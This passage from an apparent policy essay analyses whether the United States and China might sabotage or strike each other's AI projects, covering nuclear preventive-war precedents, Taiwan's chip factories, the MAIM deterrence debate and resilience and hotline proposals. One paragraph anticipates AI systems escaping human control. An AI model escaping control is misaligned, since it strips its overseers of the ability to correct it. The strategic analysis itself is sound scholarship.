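The closest precedents are the occasions when a government saw a rival about to get nuclear weapons. The first came while the United States was the only country that had them. In early 1946 General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, argued that a realistic America would destroy the bomb programme of any country that was not a firm and trusted ally. The United States did not attack, although the expected shift in power was enormous. It had few bombs and faced a large Soviet army in Europe. In 1950, after the first Soviet test, the American strategy paper NSC-68 rejected preventive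 war, partly on the grounds that even a heavy atomic attack probably would not make the Soviet Union surrender.

American officials considered attacking China's nuclear weapons programme in 1963 and 1964. William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson reconstructed their deliberations from declassified documents in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (2000). In July 1963 President Kennedy told his envoy in Moscow to find out whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would act against the programme or accept American action. Khrushchev showed no interest. The next year a State Department study concluded that a Chinese bomb would not change the balance of power enough to justify an attack. President Johnson's advisers decided against an unprovoked strike in September 1964, a month before China tested its first bomb.

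The study was right about the balance of power, at least for the following decades. Conflict was not inevitable either. In 1972 President Nixon visited Beijing, and the two countries began to cooperate against the Soviet Union. A strike in 1964 might have prevented that partnership.

In August 1969, after Soviet and Chinese soldiers had killed each other on their disputed border, a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked an American official how the United States would respond to a Soviet strike on China's nuclear sites. Chinese leaders took the danger seriously enough to leave Beijing that October, and they resumed talks on the border. The Soviet Union never struck, and it may have been bluffing. China's few nuclear bombs and the prospect of a long land war against its enormous army were both reasons for caution.

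In June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed the Osirak reactor near Baghdad. Iraq had no nuclear weapons and was already fighting Iran, so it could do little to retaliate. But the attack may have made the nuclear threat worse. In *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argued from Iraqi sources that Iraq's nuclear programme had lacked direction before the strike, and that Saddam Hussein responded with a secret and far more determined effort to build a bomb. A strike on a data centre could have a similar effect if it persuaded the target country's leaders that AI was worth a crash programme.

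In June 2025 Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites, and nine days later American bombers struck three of them, including a plant deep under a mountain. Iran fired missiles at an American base in Qatar after giving warning, and a ceasefire soon followed. But international inspectors lost track of Iran's highly enriched uranium, and by March 2026 Iran and the United States were at war again. That month Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. The bombing was wartime retaliation, not a preventive strike, but it showed that a medium-sized power can hit data centres in other countries.

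Both programmes that were attacked, Iraq's and Iran's, belonged to states without nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union did not attack China's programme in 1969, when China could have retaliated with a few nuclear weapons. The sample is too small to prove that nuclear weapons made the difference, but it is consistent with the worked example. It is also reassuring about AI, because China and the United States already have nuclear weapons.

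Nuclear weapons do not protect a country against every attack. In June 2025, more than three years into its war with Russia, Ukraine smuggled drones deep into the country and struck bombers at several airfields, and Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps found in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010) that states were more likely to attack a country's nuclear programme, or consider doing so, if they had recently fought that country. This suggests that the main danger is an existing conflict, and for the United States and China the obvious candidate is Taiwan.

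### Taiwan: chips and an older dispute

China has claimed Taiwan since 1949, when the Chinese civil war ended with the losing side in control of the island, and it has never ruled out taking Taiwan by force. The United States sells Taiwan weapons and deliberately leaves unclear whether it would fight to defend the island. The chipmaker TSMC has its main factories there. Rendall and colleagues think an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war.

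Some people think the factories protect Taiwan, an idea the journalist Craig Addison called the "silicon shield" in his 2001 book of that name. An invasion would interrupt the supply of chips to China's own industries, and capturing the factories would probably not restore it. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, said in 2022 that nobody could control the company by force, because its factories would stop working without materials, software and help from Europe, Japan and the United States.

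Export controls have weakened one of China's reasons not to attack Taiwan. If American rules keep Chinese companies from buying TSMC's best AI chips, China has less to lose from an attack that stops production. Selling China Nvidia's H200, which TSMC manufactures, has the opposite effect because it gives Chinese developers a reason to want the factories running. China also imports large numbers of ordinary chips from Taiwan.

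The opposite argument is that the factories give Beijing a reason to attack, even if it could not run them. TSMC makes the chips that Nvidia and other American companies design, so a war that closed its factories would hurt American AI developers more than Chinese ones, who increasingly use chips from SMIC on the mainland. A Chinese leader who believed that compute would decide the future might see a blockade or invasion as a way to close the gap with the United States. Jared McKinney and Peter Harris proposed in *Broken Nest* (2021) that Taiwan should threaten to destroy the factories if China invaded. That threat might deter a government that wanted the chips, but not one that only wanted to deny them to the United States.

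Closing the factories would, however, be a slow way to win an AI race. American companies would keep their far larger stock of chips and could run them for years. If an intelligence explosion took only months, those chips might decide the race before the shortage mattered. TSMC has also begun to make advanced chips in Arizona. The temptation is therefore strongest for a Chinese government that expects a long race and thinks it is losing.

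Powell's theory also explains why the two governments would find it hard to bargain over Taiwan. A concession today can make a rival stronger and lead to further demands. States can usually manage this if power shifts in small steps, but a single transfer that makes one side much stronger can cause a war. China gaining control of Taiwan would be such a transfer if China could get the island's chip factories working. Even if it couldn't, control of the island would improve China's military position in the Pacific.

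AI could also affect the timing of a war. Fearon expects AGI to help defenders more than attackers in conventional fighting, because better sensors and targeting would make soldiers crossing open ground easier to hit. An army invading Taiwan would have to cross about 130 kilometres of sea. Chinese leaders would have a reason to attack sooner if they expected American AI to make the island much harder to take in five years, and a reason to wait if they expected their own forces to improve faster.

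The dispute over Taiwan is older than the island's chip factories, and China would want Taiwan even if it made no chips. A war could start over a Taiwanese election or a collision at sea and still spread to the two powers' AI industries. Mueller notes that in a war over Taiwan either power might attack the other's AI industry to put pressure on its government or to weaken its economy and armed forces. Because the two countries would already be fighting, the fear of starting a war would no longer deter attacks on data centres.

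## Could threats of sabotage deter a bid for dominance?

A government that fears a foreign AI project can slow it down without starting a war, by spying on it, secretly interfering with it or threatening to do worse. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) bases a theory of deterrence on these options. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation. Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang then headed Scale AI, which supplies data for training models.

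The term mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) is modelled on mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear standoff in which each side could still destroy the other after being attacked. Under MAIM, a country would expect its rivals to sabotage any attempt to dominate the world through AI, and if it were sure enough of this, it would not try.

### Why the threat might already exist

A foreign superintelligence would threaten other countries whether or not its developer kept control of it, so their governments would have a reason to stop the project. According to Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, a state that seeks an AI monopoly "must assume competitors will maim their project before it nears completion".

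Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), replying to critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, argue that such a project would be easy to disrupt. The best models need billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres too large and hot to put underground easily. Security at most AI companies is poor, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Intelligence agencies would need little persuading, since they already spy on rivals' technology and prepare to disrupt it.

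Covert sabotage is near the bottom of the ladder of possible responses, followed by open cyberattacks, military strikes on data centres and, at the top, attacks on targets unrelated to AI. A government would start low, which would show that it was serious and give the other side a chance to stop.

This could easily go wrong, so the three men also suggest ways to make deterrence more stable. Governments would tell each other which AI projects they would not tolerate and how they would respond. They would build large data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people, and would avoid fortifying them. They would learn to distinguish a dangerous project from a data centre that runs a consumer chatbot. Eventually they might allow inspections, perhaps with the help of AI, and rely less on spies.

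The paper therefore makes both a prediction and a recommendation, which has confused the debate about it. A critic can accept that governments will be tempted to sabotage each other's projects and still think it unwise to adopt sabotage as a doctrine.

### How MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence

MAIM at first threatens only an AI project, rather than a country's cities as mutual assured destruction does. This makes the threat less risky to carry out and therefore more credible, but also much less frightening.

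MAIM also differs from nuclear deterrence in its timing. A nuclear power retaliates after an attack, and if its submarines are safe, it can wait until it is sure what has happened. A government that relies on MAIM, however, must act before its rival's superintelligence exists, because afterwards it may be unable to. Michael Mazarr, a RAND researcher, argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that this "inverts the true logic" of the Cold War, when peace depended on neither side being able to win by striking first. He proposes mutual restraint and resilience instead.

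Mutual assured destruction and mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) both require countries to leave something exposed. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty that limited missile defences, which kept their cities vulnerable, but each went on protecting its nuclear weapons. Under MAIM, countries would have to leave the AI projects themselves open to attack.

The largest difference between sabotage and nuclear attack is that the victim of sabotage can start again, whereas no government could expect to recover from hundreds of nuclear explosions in any period that mattered to it. For this reason, Hendrycks and Khoja hope only that MAIM would hold back destabilising projects for some years, until governments had something more reliable.

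In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that made nuclear deterrence effective. They think MAIM lacks four of them: a nuclear attack unmistakably crosses a red line, the victim can see it coming, the victim knows who launched it, and both sides understand the conditions that make deterrence work. Wildeford and Delaney are unsure whether MAIM has the other three: the victim's own weapons would survive an attack, those weapons would get through, and nuclear weapons don't act on their own.

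Hendrycks and Khoja object that this list judges MAIM as if it depended on retaliation, when fear of sabotage can discourage a project even if nobody can trace the saboteur. They are right about that, but secrecy creates another problem for their escalation ladder, in which early attacks are supposed to warn the target that it has gone too far. An engineer whose training run fails may blame a software bug, so the failure conveys no warning unless somebody gives up secrecy and admits responsibility.

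### Could rivals see a bid for dominance coming?

A government can only stop a dangerous project in time if it knows about it. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist at Virginia Commonwealth University, thinks both the United States and China would often misjudge the other's progress. American officials might see China stockpiling chips and conclude that it was close to superintelligence, when it was only preparing a national cloud service. Or American spies might miss a new way of designing models, and China could win the race before the United States acted.

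Spies can count chips and data centres fairly well, but progress also depends on better algorithms and more efficient use of data. Arnold's example is R1, a model the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. DeepSeek trained it for much less than American companies were spending on comparable models, and officials from the Biden and Trump administrations said it had surprised them.

The surprise did the United States little strategic harm, because DeepSeek published the model and it was at most slightly ahead of the best American models. An intelligence explosion would probably need far more compute, which is harder to hide. But the case shows that an intelligence service can watch a rival's hardware closely and still misjudge its software.

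Arnold also worries about speed and the number of laboratories to watch. At least a dozen American laboratories were developing frontier models when he wrote in August 2025. He thinks China would find monitoring easier than the United States would, since American companies have lax security and an open society is easier to spy on. American analysts can study the many models that Chinese companies publish, but they would find it harder to get inside the companies.

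AI capabilities can advance a long way without rivals seeing it. The cryptographic discoveries of December 2026, for example, came from unreleased models. Chinese intelligence may have known of the advance, but if the Chinese government had relied on published models, it would have learned of it from a press statement.

Even a good intelligence service would raise many false alarms if real bids for dominance were rare. Suppose one in 20 suspicious projects is a real bid, and analysts correctly identify 90% of the real ones but also wrongly flag 10% of the rest. The chance that a flagged project is real is then

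(0.05 × 0.9) / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1) ≈ 0.32.

About two alarms in three would be false. These numbers are invented, but the share of false alarms rises as real bids become rarer. A government could wait for better evidence, but Arnold points out that waiting looks dangerous if missing a real bid means permanent subordination. Each side would also know that the other was thinking the same way and might strike first.

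More spying would help governments judge a rival's progress only up to a point. An agent who learns enough to tell how close a laboratory is to superintelligence may also learn enough to help their own country build it, so the victim can't tell whether the spy came to monitor or to steal. A government that feared sabotage would also have good reason to mislead foreign analysts about its progress.

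Hendrycks and Khoja accept most of this but blame superintelligence, which they say would make rivals nervous even if nobody had heard of MAIM. They think poor visibility would push states towards early attacks by default, and that transparency would reduce the danger. But inspection would be difficult. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, note that military and civilian AI are often functionally identical, so a foreign inspector would need to see military and commercial secrets to tell them apart.

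### Where would the red line be?

A red line is an action that a government says it will not tolerate. Hendrycks's main example is using thousands of AI systems to do AI research without human help, which he calls an "intelligence recursion". This process would drive an intelligence explosion.

David Abecassis tests the idea in *Refining MAIM* (2025), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence. He sets out seven conditions for successful deterrence, three of which concern the red line. A country must be unable to do what is forbidden without crossing the line, its rivals must be able to detect a crossing, and everyone must know where the line is.

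Abecassis thinks a red line at fully automated research comes too late. By the time a rival noticed, verified the report and agreed on a response, the project might already have succeeded. Engineers could also easily approach the line in small steps. They might first let AI write code, then run experiments, then choose which experiments to run, and no single step would be large enough to justify an attack.

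Moving the line back to the abilities that make automated research possible is also difficult because developers can't improve only the harmless abilities. A model that is better at ordinary programming is probably also better at building AI. Developers can't predict exactly what a new model will be able to do, so foreign spies can't either, and developers often make a model more capable after its main training is over.

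Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most forecasts expect a recursion to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to act. They also argue that deterrence doesn't need a precise line. American generals have said they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on vital infrastructure with nuclear weapons, without defining "sufficiently", and no rival has taken down the American power grid. In their view, governments can start with a vague warning about AI and clarify it through talks.

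The comparison with the power grid is imperfect because a cyberattack that blacks out a country is obvious to everyone, even if they disagree about the response. People outside a laboratory may not notice when AI takes over the last important research task from its engineers. A government can deter rivals by being ambiguous about how it will respond, but uncertainty about whether anyone has crossed the line mostly causes mistakes.

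Events since 2025 have made the choice of line look more awkward. Hendrycks and Khoja say most frontier companies plan to automate AI research, and the Chinese developer Zhipu has a similar aim. If governments took the line seriously, they would have to prepare to attack companies that have announced they intend to cross it.

Mazarr doubts that there will be a decisive moment. He expects superintelligence to come from "a thousand incremental steps" and to reach some fields years before others. If he is right, a government would have no clear time to attack, but it would also have less to fear.

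Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, at making advanced chips or gathering large numbers of them in data centres. Inspectors could count chips and data centres more easily. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, proposed something similar in a 2023 article for *Time*, in which countries that agreed to stop frontier development would be willing to bomb a data centre that broke the rules. The drawback is that everyone would have to give up or delay the benefits of more advanced AI. Both governments would also have to reverse their policies, since they now encourage building very large data centres.

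### Would sabotage stop a project or only delay it?

The threat described by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang works mostly by denial, which means making a bid for dominance likely to fail. Abecassis doubts that sabotage could make failure likely enough to deter such a bid. The best-known precedent he cites is Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges around 2010. It is one of the most successful acts of sabotage ever made public, yet by his figures it probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached.

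A simple calculation shows why partial success may not deter anyone. Let *V* be what a government would gain from winning the race, *c* the cost of its project, and *p* the chance that sabotage stops it. If failure costs the government nothing beyond the project, trying is worth (1 − *p*)*V* − *c*. The threat deters only if

*p* > 1 − *c*/*V*.

If winning is worth 100 times the cost of the project, sabotage must work more than 99% of the time to deter a country from trying. The belief that superintelligence would be immensely valuable gives rivals a reason to attack, but it also makes the project very hard to deter.

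Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr make a related objection in a RAND commentary, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025). They argue that a country threatened with sabotage may as well pursue its project, because the worst outcome of ignoring the threat is losing the project, which it would also give up by obeying.

If rivals also impose a loss *P* as punishment whenever they stop the project, the threat deters when *p* is greater than (*V* − *c*)/(*V* + *P*). A punishment as large as the prize lowers the necessary success rate from 99% to about 50%. But the rivals would then be threatening much more than the loss of some chips. Abecassis expects MAIM to drift towards this kind of punishment, with attacks on targets outside AI, which would be much more likely to lead to war.

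Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the threat of sabotage would be useful even against a country determined to build superintelligence. The country would have to spend money on protection instead of research, and it might choose less alarming methods. If it ignored every warning, its rivals would at least know what it wanted. The extra spending would raise *c*, but protection is meant to lower *p*, so a country that protected itself well could be harder to deter.

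Wildeford and Delaney think a determined government could put data centres underground or spread training across many sites. Hendrycks and Khoja say this would take a long time and leave the country less competitive in the meantime. A defender of MAIM who commented on Wildeford and Delaney's article suggested that governments could threaten to attack any large underground data centre during construction, when the work would be visible.

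The advice to stay vulnerable conflicts with other sensible policies. It contradicts Burdette and Demelash's call for dispersed and hardened data centres. *Superintelligence Strategy* itself recommends keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists, and a company that left its systems open to Chinese intelligence might also leave them open to criminals. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence), Delaney writes that supporters of MAIM would have to accept, among other things, less than the highest level of cybersecurity.

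A delay could still be very valuable to the country that is behind. Sabotage that set American developers back a year could erase their current lead of months, and a delay would matter even more during an intelligence explosion. The same commenter counted stealing a model as a kind of maiming, since it narrows the gap without destroying anything.

This assumes that the United States would not respond in kind. Abecassis reports that in tabletop exercises the two sides commonly sabotaged each other's AI projects, and that both slowed down but neither stopped.

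Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that deterrence could slow AI for a while but is unlikely to halt it permanently. Better algorithms and chips gradually reduce the hardware needed for a given level of AI, and engineers are learning to train models across separate sites. A developer may eventually be able to pass today's frontier without a giant data centre.

They also expect covert methods to become less effective. A well-funded project could use its own AI to find and repair flaws in its software, and better surveillance could expose saboteurs. If spies and hackers could no longer get in, a government that wanted to keep up the threat would have only missiles left, without the milder steps that are supposed to give both sides time to think.

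A country that is behind in AI has the most reason to sabotage its rival, but it may also have weaker tools for doing so. China could be the first to face this problem. Kimi K3's weaker results in the British and American cyber tests are some evidence that China's tools are weaker, although Chinese intelligence agencies have skilled people and may have better models than the public ones. An American lead in AI could therefore make American projects harder to sabotage just as China became more worried about them.

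### What happened when data centres came under fire

Iran's attacks on Amazon in March 2026 are the best evidence of what force can do to a modern data centre. The United States and Israel killed Iran's supreme leader on 28 February, and Iran fired drones and missiles at Gulf states in response, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Amazon cloud unit's data centers in UAE, Bahrain damaged in drone strikes* (2026). Drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and another drone exploded near a third in Bahrain. The Uptime Institute, which sets standards for data centres, called this the first confirmed military attack on a "hyperscale" cloud company, one that rents out computing on a very large scale, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*.

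Amazon had spread its operations in the Emirates across three groups of data centres so that if one failed, the others could take over. Iran's first attack disabled two at once, which defeated the usual backup plans, according to TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*, and customers of banks, payment services and delivery companies lost access. Iran struck again later in the war. Tom's Hardware's *Amazon's Middle East data centers damaged by Iran drone and missile attacks* reports that during the truce that followed, Amazon still expected repairs to take months.

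This supports Hendrycks and Khoja's view that data centres are exposed. The American lead in AI is also measured in months, as are the repairs. If the damaged buildings had contained the only computers capable of training a leading model, its developer could have lost its advantage.

But the attacks did not noticeably slow American AI, and American models set new records that autumn. The facilities mostly ran everyday services. They were also in small states near Iran that had no nuclear weapons, and the war had already begun. *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE* notes that the American armed forces, which run an unclassified version of Anthropic's Claude on Amazon's cloud, did not say whether the attacks had affected them.

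Ukraine had more success with dispersal. *Defending Ukraine* (Microsoft, 2022) reports that a Russian missile hit a Ukrainian government data centre early in the invasion. Shortly before the war, Ukraine had changed its law so that ministries could store data with cloud companies, and it moved much of its data to other European countries. The government kept working. Amazon's sites in the Emirates were all within range of the same attacker, whereas Russia would have had to attack NATO countries to reach the data Ukraine had moved.

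An AI developer could protect a finished model by keeping copies abroad, but it could not move tens of thousands of chips so easily. A strike would therefore be much better at interrupting the training of the next model than at depriving the developer of its current one.

### Threatening a nuclear power

The American data centres most important for frontier AI are on US soil, so China would have to decide whether attacking them was worth risking nuclear war. Rehman and colleagues doubt that a threat to attack them would be believable. As Mazarr summarises their case, neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

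The number of targets an attacker must hit depends on its goal. Crippling a whole AI industry could require hundreds of strikes, but stopping one training run might require hitting only a few data centres. Defenders of MAIM usually have the smaller task in mind, which remains feasible only while frontier training stays concentrated in a few places and the attacker knows which ones.

Wildeford and Delaney think even a cyberattack could be too dangerous for China to attempt, because the American nuclear policy of 2018 left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging one. Hendrycks and Khoja use essentially the same threat to show that vague red lines can deter. If this threat deters attacks on American infrastructure, it may also deter attacks on American data centres, in which case China could not credibly threaten to carry out MAIM.

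The escalation ladder is meant to solve this problem. China could begin with something too small to justify a nuclear response and go further only if the United States ignored it. Hendrycks and Khoja consider an attempt to dominate the world through superintelligence an aggressive act, and see sabotage as self-defence. Governments now treat AI training as normal business, but Hendrycks and Khoja expect attitudes to change. Mutual assured destruction would also have sounded absurd to many people in 1930.

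Both sides can also climb the escalation ladder. A government that had publicly threatened an attack would look weak if it did nothing when its rival crossed the line. This makes the threat more credible, but it also makes a false alarm more dangerous, because backing down becomes harder. Rehman and colleagues expect each side to watch the other with an intensity "verging on paranoia", and they fear "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

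Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe how threats of sabotage might lead to a nuclear crisis. A government wrongly believes that its rival is training the most advanced AI yet in a certain data centre, perhaps because the rival has started to hide its work. The government then fires missiles at the data centre to keep its threat credible. They add that everyone involved has to understand the rules, and that some official may not have heard about them.

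Hendrycks and Khoja argue that critics are objecting to the race to superintelligence itself, which would frighten governments with or without a doctrine of deterrence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum partly agree. They can't say whether deterrence or an unrestrained race is more likely to lead to nuclear war, and they would still consider deterrence if there were strong evidence that a catastrophe or a decisive advantage was close.

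In September 2025, Hendrycks and Khoja likened MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme by force. That comparison is less reassuring now, because the United States and Iran were at war again five months later. Attacking Iran was also much less risky than attacking a nuclear power would be.

### How likely is it to work?

Delaney's December 2025 review breaks the argument into three steps and gives a probability for each. He sees a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. If so, he sees a 60% chance that Chinese attacks would delay American AI by at least six months and, if they did, a 60% chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war.

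Multiplying the three probabilities gives 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 0.25, which Delaney presents as the chance that MAIM slows AI by six months or more. But by his definitions, the first two steps are enough to cause that delay, and their combined probability is 42%. The 25% is better understood as the chance that China attacks effectively and the United States then gives in.

Both numbers leave out the outcome that supporters of MAIM want most, in which the United States holds back because it expects sabotage and China never has to attack. Delaney mentions this possibility but does not estimate it separately. His probabilities are personal judgements, and he treats the steps as largely independent, although he notes that China would be less willing to attack if it expected the United States to fight back. The estimates are mainly useful for showing that someone can think each step is more likely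 than not and still doubt the whole argument.

### Has any government adopted the idea?

No government is known to have adopted MAIM, and neither Washington nor Beijing has publicly threatened to attack the other's AI projects to prevent superintelligence. In an essay that appears to date from early 2026, Mazarr writes that neither side seems to think this way. American officials assume the United States is ahead and can stay there. Most reports on Chinese thinking describe a long contest in which using AI well matters as much as building the best model.

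Delaney adds that influential people in China are more likely than their American counterparts to doubt that today's kind of AI will lead to superintelligence. The article on an intelligence explosion in the party journal *Qiushi* suggests this may be changing, but it warned of a danger to humanity and made no threat against data centres.

Both governments may have made secret plans for sabotage. That would fit the prediction in *Superintelligence Strategy* that states will want the option, but a plan cannot deter a rival that does not know about it. Abecassis asks why, apart from export controls, nobody has yet seen threats or sabotage aimed at stopping AI progress. This is probably because the gap between the two countries is still small and few leaders believe that anyone is about to win. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang were right that AI projects are vulnerable, but the two countries do not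 yet share the expectation of sabotage that would turn this vulnerability into deterrence.

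## Could the race be made stable without such threats?

Threats of sabotage do nothing to weaken the beliefs that might lead a frightened government to attack, such as the belief that its rival will soon pull far ahead and use that lead to dominate. Several researchers would rather weaken these beliefs directly, through promises, preparation, better communication or inspection.

### Promises backed by resilience

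In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr proposes an alternative he calls "Resilient Equilibrium". It begins with the United States and China formally promising not to attack each other's AI projects. Washington could make this promise part of its official doctrine. American leaders would also avoid using new AI capabilities in ways that suggest they mean to subjugate other countries. The two governments could work together against dangers that both fear, such as terrorists who use AI to design biological weapons.

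Mazarr admits there is too little trust for such promises to work alone, so he also proposes measures to provide assurance. Washington would be open about its intentions and learn as much as possible about Chinese AI, so that a rumour of a breakthrough would be less likely to cause panic. It would also keep investing in AI, because a country that has not fallen far behind has less reason to act desperately.

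The most important part of Mazarr's proposal is resilience. Developers would disperse, conceal and harden their data centres and keep spare capacity. Hospitals, power companies and other essential services would prepare to keep working, if less well, during an AI-assisted attack. Each country would also keep enough ways to retaliate that an attacker could not expect to go unpunished. This is his substitute for the nuclear missiles that would have survived a first strike in the Cold War.

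A Chinese official considering sabotage would then expect it to achieve little. But if only the United States became resilient, that official would also have less hope of stopping an American lead and no more protection against it. China would need comparable defences to feel safer.

Mazarr's plan depends on his expectation that superintelligence will arrive in many small steps. Like Fearon, he expects testing and production to take time, and he thinks fields such as biology and strategy are too unpredictable for even a very intelligent system to master quickly. He expects a series of smaller shocks, including AI systems escaping control and cyberattacks on infrastructure, that neither country could prevent by attacking the other's data centres.

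Mazarr accepts that a single clear threshold could change how leaders think. If he is wrong about the pace of AI progress, the promises are the weakest part of the plan, because neither country could be sure the other would keep them.

Karl Mueller, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, suggests a partial remedy. He argues that rewards work best when they continue only as long as the other side behaves well. A regular supply of chips or shared research would give both governments something to lose each year, whereas a promise not to attack is easy to make. Mueller also favours most protective measures, because a hardened data centre gives its owner little power to attack anyone.

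### Preparing to lose the race

RAND researchers Frelinger and Mueller (2026) go further in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, asking how the United States could avoid disaster whichever way the race goes. In nuclear planning, to "ride out" an attack means to absorb it and still be able to respond, so leaders don't have to launch their missiles at the first warning. The researchers want the same freedom to wait in AI. Under their strategy, the United States would make its AI industry harder to disrupt and develop defences against a rival's new AI-enabled weapons, without slowing AI down or trying to win the race.

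*Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), an anonymous blogger's review of the strategy, lists some of the measures, including backup infrastructure, protection for key staff, a new agency to develop countermeasures quickly, and an intelligence centre to watch AI development abroad. The centre would look for specific dangerous uses of AI, which may be easier to spot than the moment a laboratory reaches AGI.

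The worked example of preventive war shows how this could change a decision. There, fighting immediately was worth 4 and peace at most 1.9, because the country expected its share of the disputed prize to fall from a half to a fifth after its rival's breakthrough. If preparation let the country win a share *s* after the breakthrough, peace would be worth up to

1 + 9(*s* − 0.1).

This is more than 4 when *s* is above about 0.43. The country can prefer peace without cancelling out its rival's advantage, as long as it loses only a little ground.

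Jackson (2026), another RAND researcher, thinks the country that loses the race might even end up better off. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* expects accidents to become a normal consequence of advanced AI, drawing on the sociologist Charles Perrow's argument that accidents are inevitable in complex systems whose parts depend closely on one another. Suppose the leading country gains 100 a year from advanced AI and loses 40 to accidents and misuse. A second country reaches advanced AI two years later but manages the risks better and loses only 20. Its total net gains would match the leader's eight years after the leader started. This would reassure a government that feared economic decline, but not one that expected the leader to overthrow it within those eight years.

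The blogger's main objection to Rideout is similarly that, if AI improved itself, each countermeasure could arrive too late to stop the weapon it was meant for. *Analytical Evaluation Report* warns that riding out the transition "may merely postpone strategic irrelevance". In an intelligence explosion, a country that had fallen behind would probably have to rely on its nuclear deterrent, which Fearon expects to survive.

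Resilience also costs money and may slow AI development. In his earlier essay, Mueller points out that a country pays most of the cost in advance, and that partial protection may be worth little because an attacker can target the weak points. Private companies may resist paying for defences they don't think they need.

The blogger adds that Beijing could mistake American defences for preparations for a conflict. Some American analysts made a similar mistake about the Soviet Union in the 1970s, when they took its shelters and evacuation plans as a sign that Moscow believed it could win a nuclear war.

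### Hotlines and rules for dangerous encounters

Confidence-building measures are a more modest way to calm a rival. Lonergan describes them as voluntary, non-binding steps that make rivals less opaque and help them communicate. She notes that they would not slow AI development or change which country is ahead, and that they have no means of enforcement. They are meant to prevent unintended escalation. An official who saw something alarming could ask about it before acting, which would be valuable if most alarms were false. The channel for AI incidents that Washington and Beijing agreed to create in September 2026 is one such measure.

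*Build cooperation cycles not security spirals* (Ashford, 2021) traces these measures to the Berlin and Cuban crises of the early 1960s. During the Cuban missile crisis, some messages between Washington and Moscow took hours to arrive. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a hotline, which carried written messages by cable, with a radio link as a backup.

The hotline's first serious test was the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967. Israeli forces attacked the American surveillance ship USS Liberty, apparently by mistake, and killed 34 people. As American forces rushed to the ship, President Johnson used the line to tell the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that they were not moving against Soviet forces, according to eNCA's *For 60 years, a hotline aims to keep cool*. In an account reproduced in Atomic Archive's *Hot Line Agreement (1963)*, the State Department also credits the line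 with preventing possible misunderstandings about the American fleet.

The United States and the Soviet Union used the hotline almost two dozen times during the Six-Day War, VOA reports. But Simon and Simon conclude in *The Soviet Use of the Moscow-Washington Hotline in the Six-Day War* that it was a poor channel for negotiating. Soviet leaders used it for much more than its creators had intended, and it worked less well when ordinary diplomacy could not keep up. It was good for explaining sudden military movements but less useful for settling the underlying dispute.

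The 1972 agreement on incidents at sea dealt with a different danger, the harassment between American and Soviet crews that had gone on for years. In May 1967 an American destroyer collided with two Soviet warships in two days. The agreement required captains to keep clear of the other side's formations and not to simulate attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at passing ships. Naval officers from both countries met every year to discuss violations.

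Another Arab-Israeli war tested both arrangements in October 1973. Large American and Soviet fleets crowded into the eastern Mediterranean, and Soviet ships followed American aircraft carriers closely. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, warned that the Soviet Union might send troops to the region on its own, and the United States raised the alert level of its forces worldwide. Neither fleet fired on the other. The naval rules may have helped, but both governments already had good reason to avoid a battle. They also used the hotline during the war, but it did not prevent the alert.

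Rules for safe encounters also work badly if one side objects to the encounters themselves. In 1988 Soviet warships deliberately bumped two American ships in the Black Sea, in waters that Moscow claimed as its own. In the South China Morning Post's *US and China should learn from the Cold War*, Zhou Bo, a retired Chinese colonel, describes a similar deadlock. American officers want to discuss how ships and aircraft can meet safely near China, while Chinese officers want the Americans to stay away. The same could happen in AI if Washington offered to explain its data centres while Beijing asked it to lift export controls.

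A government can also refuse to answer, as China's defence minister did in February 2023 when his American counterpart called after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. But some Chinese officers want better arrangements. In *A Review of U.S.-USSR Confidence-Building Measures During the Cold War*, Ge recommends them to Beijing, with private channels and roughly equal concessions.

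An essay in Lawfare suggests modelling an AI hotline on the 1963 agreement and a 1971 agreement in which the superpowers promised to tell each other immediately about an accidental nuclear explosion or other nuclear incident that could start a war. A government might similarly report that a company had lost control of an AI system that could spread abroad. However, a hotline cannot reassure a government whose fears are justified. A failure inside a laboratory may also stay secret unless someone chooses to report it, unlike a near-collision at sea, which both captains know about.

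### Could inspectors check a limit on AI?

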